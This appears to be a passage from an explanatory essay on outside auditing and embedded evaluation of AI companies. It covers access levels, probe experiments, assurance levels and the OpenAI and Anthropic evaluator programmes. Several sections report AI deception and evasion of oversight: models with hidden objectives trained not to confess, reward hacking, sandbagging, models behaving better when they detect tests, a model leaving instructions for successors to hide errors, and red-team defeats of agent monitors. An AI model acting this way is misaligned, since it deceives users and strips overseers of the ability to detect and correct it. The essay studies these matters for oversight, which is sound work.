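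Bonta let OpenAI decide how to make its chatbot safer. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), adding that his office was interested in the outcome. This division of labour is sensible when the company understands its product better than officials do, but the state may learn that a safeguard was inadequate only after someone has died.

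By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. None of these allegations has been proven.

Florida has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. Naming Altman is one answer to the problem of many hands, since he had authority over the whole company. Florida will still need evidence of what he knew and did. Without it, he could become a scapegoat, like Uber's safety driver.

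The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has looked into both kinds of harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include false claims about safety, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence.

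## What an outside audit needs to see

Courts and investigators usually look for evidence after an AI system has caused harm, but outside auditors can look for it earlier. They check a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and report a conclusion. How much they can conclude depends on whether they have access to only a model's outputs, its internal workings as well, or also the company's records and staff.

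### Testing outputs

Auditors who see only a model's outputs send it requests and read its replies. This requires little help from the developer and tests the replies that affect users, but it may miss rare failures.

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials of a chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor works out the failure rate at which that probability would be only 5 percent:

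(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If an auditor runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. If people use the chatbot a billion times, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean a million failures. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish this. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, so an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure.

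Even three million trials are informative only if they resemble real use. Thousands of rewordings of one question are not independent trials, and an attacker will choose the requests most likely to succeed. The calculation is also invalid if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Levels of access

Researchers call access to inputs and outputs alone "black-box" access. With "white-box" access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). "Grey-box" access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word.

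According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators at the most advanced developers had only black-box access, usually to the same product as ordinary users.

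### Access, queries and computing power

Companies resist showing auditors a model's internals, so it is useful to know how much the internals add. Goyal and colleagues measured this alongside two other resources. In each experiment they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit, and they varied three quantities:

- access (ℓ), from the model's final output, through its raw scores or word probabilities, to the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output
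- data (n), the number of queries the auditor can make
- compute (p), the number of parameters in the probe

For each combination, the method keeps the best score among the tested probe designs, written P(ℓ, n, p). These scores form a performance surface, whose contour lines connect combinations that produce equally good audits.

Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Question for the probe | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
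|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulated evidence | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Lie detection | Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

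A classifier sorts inputs into categories, here only two. If a lender's classifier approved 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, its fairness gap would be 0.15. In this task, extra queries and compute helped more than access to the model's internals. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes, which use more compute, reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs.

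In the second task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might hide one applicant's rejection by reporting the result for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that were close to the original and that the model had classified with similar confidence.

Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final yes or no scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. With full access, the average was still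 only about 0.69, so many manipulated responses remained hard to detect.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true. A separate instruction, hidden from the probe, told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The dataset for each language model contained about 450 statements and at least 5,000 transcripts, and the researchers set aside 30 percent of the statements for testing.

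Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but access to one hidden layer raised that to 0.98 and let them score 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the language models, the probes did no better than chance on one new kind of lie, in which the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more training transcripts usually made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned peculiarities of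 the lies they were trained on.

### When one resource can replace another

One resource can replace another if having more of it makes up for having less of the other, so that the audit is equally good. An auditor measuring a fairness gap can use more queries instead of access to the model's internals and lose little. But no number of queries helped detect manipulated evidence when the auditor saw only the final yes-or-no answer. In lie detection, more transcripts made up for most of the missing access on average, and for all of it with one model, Mistral.

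Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access. A company that refuses to reveal a system's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. This trade is reasonable if the auditor knows in advance what to look for and trusts the system's answers. An auditor who gave up access to the internals because the audit covered only fairness would struggle to detect whether the developer had manipulated the responses.

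The experiments are too small to set exact terms for such a bargain. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 1,000 parameters, and Goyal and colleagues trained them all on invented data. They also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, whereas a real auditor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as lies. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs, judged on the test data, so a typical probe would do worse than the plots suggest. A different method, though, might get more from the same resources.

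The experiments' measure of compute is also narrow. It counts the size of the probe but not the compute needed to run it or to search long records, which took substantial resources in the Hugging Face investigation. The experiments show that different audits need different resources more convincingly than they show how much any real audit needs.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data made the difference, because the team that could only send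 requests through an API (a software interface) did not find it.

This is suggestive, but a single team might have failed for other reasons. The game also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which might have revealed the objective more directly.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test, with an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

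The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0 percent with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside its usual chat format. No tool for examining or altering the model's internals did as well. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

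One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by asking questions. When it used another black-box tool to have the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

These results weaken the case for requiring access to a model's internals in every audit. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the results depend partly on the auditor's skill. In one case, a tool that examined internals pointed towards the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was writing fixed answers to pass tests instead of solving the problems. A more capable auditor might have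 understood the clue. The agent never saw any training data, and its best tools required more control over the model than a public chat window gives.

A model's internals can also mislead human auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors with access to internals correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities in only one of five cases, and in two of five when they could also train the models.

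### Auditing the whole company

A thorough audit of one model can still give a false impression of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the public product while the company runs a riskier model internally.
- After the audit, the company changes a filter, an instruction or the tools the model can use.
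- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it in small steps when it works as part of an agent.
- The company protects its public interface well and its stored weights badly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of chip use might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. Incident reports and decision logs can show whether managers followed their own safety policy, and interviews can show whether staff feel pressure to ignore it.

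Tests could have shown that OpenAI's models were capable of attacking Hugging Face, but an auditor would have needed internal records or staff interviews to learn why managers resumed testing in July.

A company can choose which records to show an auditor, and staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors take random samples of logs, compare private documents with public statements, and give employees a protected way to report concerns. Random samples are particularly useful because the company cannot choose them, but the auditor must first know that the logs are complete.

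Auditing a whole company costs more than testing one product, and a broad scope can lead to a shallow review. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may focus on one area, but they ask that its report list what the audit left out, so that readers do not take a good result for one product as approval of the whole company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

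| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What may still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with a few internal documents | Differences between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
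| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision | Deception that interferes with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 would let an auditor reach a firm conclusion even if the company was trying hard to cheat, and might suit an agreement between the United States and China.

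In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with enough investment. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

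AAL-3 and AAL-4 are difficult mainly because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing from the documents they receive. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and those documents might not show it. Until somebody solves this problem, audits are better at catching carelessness than fraud.

Audits at the same level can also differ in important ways that the level doesn't show. The outside researchers at OpenAI saw far more private records of agents' behaviour than AAL-1 requires, but they could not run the main model. Readers need to know what the auditor examined as well as the audit's level.

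People who rely on an audit also need to know how freely the auditor could work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. Evaluators need to be able to ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, to see its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

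Adan and colleagues applied their framework to 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators had at most partial independence when they designed the tests but someone else controlled the computing, funding or access to models. In a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. Twelve projects are a small sample, and few resemble an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic. But an auditor who works on a developer's computers has a similar problem, because the developer can cut off access.

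### Findings that expire

An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changes materially, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed it.

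Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot reliably refuses to write malicious software as long as a particular filter is on. If the company relaxes the filter in April, the finding no longer applies, even though the model's weights are the same. Under a comparable rule in aviation, a company that no longer meets the conditions of its approval because its organisation or activities have changed must apply to amend the approval.

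Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating different parts of an audit on different schedules. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and automated monitoring would continuously track the product's settings and behaviour.

There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI system are material enough to invalidate an audit finding. Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code less wordy seemed minor but made its code worse. If every update invalidated a finding, a frequently retrained model like Cursor's Composer would almost never have a valid one. If only large updates did, small changes could add up without a review. Auditors could instead set limits on measured behaviour, although comparing versions can require thousands of conversations.

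### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, make it easier to steal a model, or expose private data. The risk exists even with black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used an API to work out features of a model's design or extract text from its training data. An auditor who works for several developers might also reveal one developer's methods to another.

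Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. They propose several ways to do this with AI:

- Auditors work at the company's offices or on devices that the company monitors.
- A small "clean team" sees the most sensitive material and stays out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Companies use such teams when they negotiate mergers.
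- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that few people see everything.
- Auditors run their tests in a secure computing environment that prevents unauthorised disclosure.
- Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties if they break them.

The secure environment should also hide the tests from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a full audit of a leading model.

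AI could also summarise documents that a company considers too sensitive to show auditors, but AI-written analyses contained serious mistakes during the investigation at OpenAI. Auditors would have to check the summaries against some of the originals, so the company could not withhold all of them.

These objections apply more to some kinds of evidence than to others. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold users' conversations, but a record of who approved a release usually contains little personal information. Security is a good reason not to let anyone copy a model's weights, but an auditor can often run tests without copying them. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

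The results of an audit can also be shared even if the evidence stays secret. Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair.

### Legal protection for researchers

To find out whether a model will help with a crime, independent researchers who have no contract with its developer may have to ask the model for that help, which can break the developer's terms of service. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability or other penalties if they meet certain conditions.

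Brundage and colleagues support limited protection for researchers against both lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly, and avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions.

Auditors with contracts may need protection from lawsuits too. If a critical report caused a developer's share price to fall, the developer might sue the auditor for far more than the auditor had earned. Small firms might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside review is most useful. But protection that is too broad could leave victims without compensation. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous product might be immune, while the developer cited the audit in its own defense.

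Developers could offer much of this protection without a law. They could publicly permit certain tests, provide a channel for reporting problems and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies do for people who find security flaws. The promise would be less secure than a law because a developer could withdraw it.

Developers would also have to distinguish researchers from attackers, whose requests can look identical, as Hugging Face's staff found during their own investigation. Researchers could register in advance, but a developer that kept the register could exclude its critics, so a university or public body would be a better choice to run it.

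## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work within a developer's offices or systems for a period, with some of an employee's access. They can see some of the internal model versions and training records that researchers testing a public model from outside cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026, although no law required them to.

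Working inside a company may also help evaluators with a weakness of ordinary tests. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave better than usual. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models think nobody is watching. An evaluator who can read records of a model's everyday work inside the company can see what it did when it had less reason to expect a test.

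### From pledges to agreements

In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require qualified outsiders to test the most capable models and give a government agency the power to block dangerous ones. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors.

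The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he pledged "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. NPR reported that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, so nobody could make a company let an evaluator in, though a company that ignored the Accord might suffer bad publicity.

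The developers still had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its models are. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about any redactions or restrictions on access. The next day Anthropic announced that METR had started work.

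### What each evaluator may see and say

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter because some designs may let a model reason without producing words that people can read.

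Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text.

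Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report under these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

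OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models secretly undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
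- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training to find and fix faults.
- **METR** will search records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

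Apollo's questions have some basis in real behavior. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

The terms differ considerably between evaluators. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the other evaluators' terms.

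| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but OpenAI approves each one |
| Duration | Unclear | 4 months | Unclear | Unclear | 6 weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems seen | Most internal systems that Anthropic's risk teams use | Selected models, partly trained versions, code, training data and monitoring records | Internal workings of models, including during training | Partly trained versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
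| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Not among its published terms |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval | Two reports | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI | After redaction | One report, which cannot give results for internal-only models |
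| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

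Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's assessors can do much less than ordinary employees, who can ask colleagues unplanned questions, read internal discussions and follow up anything odd. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She argued that interviews help evaluators discover what they have overlooked. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive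 conversation.

Each assessment is also limited in scope. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

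OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

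The lack of a standard is a difficulty, but it does not explain the shortfall, because Altman had set one when he promised employee-like access. By November, Anthropic had been giving METR something close to that for a month. OpenAI may still fulfil the promise. It and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

Limited access may be enough for some of the technical work. An evaluator checking whether a training run rewarded deception needs the training records more than the staff's messages. But the breach of Hugging Face also involved management's decision to resume testing in July, and none of the four assessors is assigned to examine such decisions. At Anthropic, METR can publish conclusions about the company's incidents and practices as well as its models.

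The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious restriction. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. The outside researchers who investigated the breach in August were able to publish findings about the prototype, so Transluce has less freedom than they did in this respect.

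Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. Both points are fair. The Accord asks for an independent evaluator but does not promise employee-like access, so OpenAI can plausibly satisfy the Accord without meeting the pledge.

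### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Both men said OpenAI linked their dismissal to their dealings with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the company really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual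 property, which he denies.

OpenAI said that all three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

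Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three allegedly shared. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But it needs to explain the rule clearly enough for employees to follow, because people who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. The three told OpenAI's safety leadership in writing that the dismissals were already having this effect on their former colleagues. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

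The approved lists that OpenAI introduced in November could at least make it clear to the employees on them that they may talk to assessors. The lists do little for an employee with a concern about another team's work, who may have to approach an assessor knowing that the company will hear of it.

When the November programme came out, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He has an obvious grievance against the company, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support much of his criticism.

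### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most detailed findings so far come from a METR project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project was separate from Anthropic's embedded programme and began before it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

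METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was that an index combining scores from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

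METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 percent, though it was very unsure of that figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate is weaker evidence because it comes from interviews and informal polls. It also seems high compared with a doubling in the rate of progress, although a company's progress depends on more than how fast its staff work.

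The findings bear directly on Anthropic's safety framework, which has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR was more cautious in its formal *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

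Anthropic normally decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. Outside access was useful here because it let people who had seen the company's private data publicly question that judgement, though they could not make Anthropic act. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its framework.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

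McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would help competitors speed up too. This is a stronger argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because faster competitors could increase the risks METR was studying. It also lets Anthropic withhold commercially valuable information for a reason outsiders cannot test. The redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to judge METR's claim that it saw no significant obstacle to further progress.

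METR has also found faults that a company could fix. In separate three-week exercises, its staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. METR published summaries in March and October 2026 and reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. A Redwood Research employee took part in the exercise at OpenAI.

### Money, friendship and bargaining power

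METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. But it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and for free computing. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. METR recently adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

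Other evaluators have more direct commercial ties. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to companies. The Information reported that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz cites this as a sign of Goodfire's independence, but he also thinks its work looks like a contractor's, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

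Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions, or find it awkward to criticise people they work alongside. Anthropic compares its programme to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and regulators can rotate them before they grow too close to the staff. OpenAI's protocols require disclosure of conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which may help.

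METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR's staff have stayed independent of the company. The headline finding, that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may not mind hearing it.

The developers can also replace an evaluator they dislike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release supports him. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

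### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that a team with an employee's access also receives as many documents as an employee, and will spend most of its time keeping up with them. In his experience, auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they have time to examine and miss problems elsewhere.

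The new arrangements are still much larger than the August investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI:

- August investigation: 3 people × 6 days = 18 working days
- METR's study of Anthropic's research: 2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days ≈ 138 working days
- Apollo at OpenAI, if all six work full-time: 6 people × 17 weeks × 5 days = 510 working days

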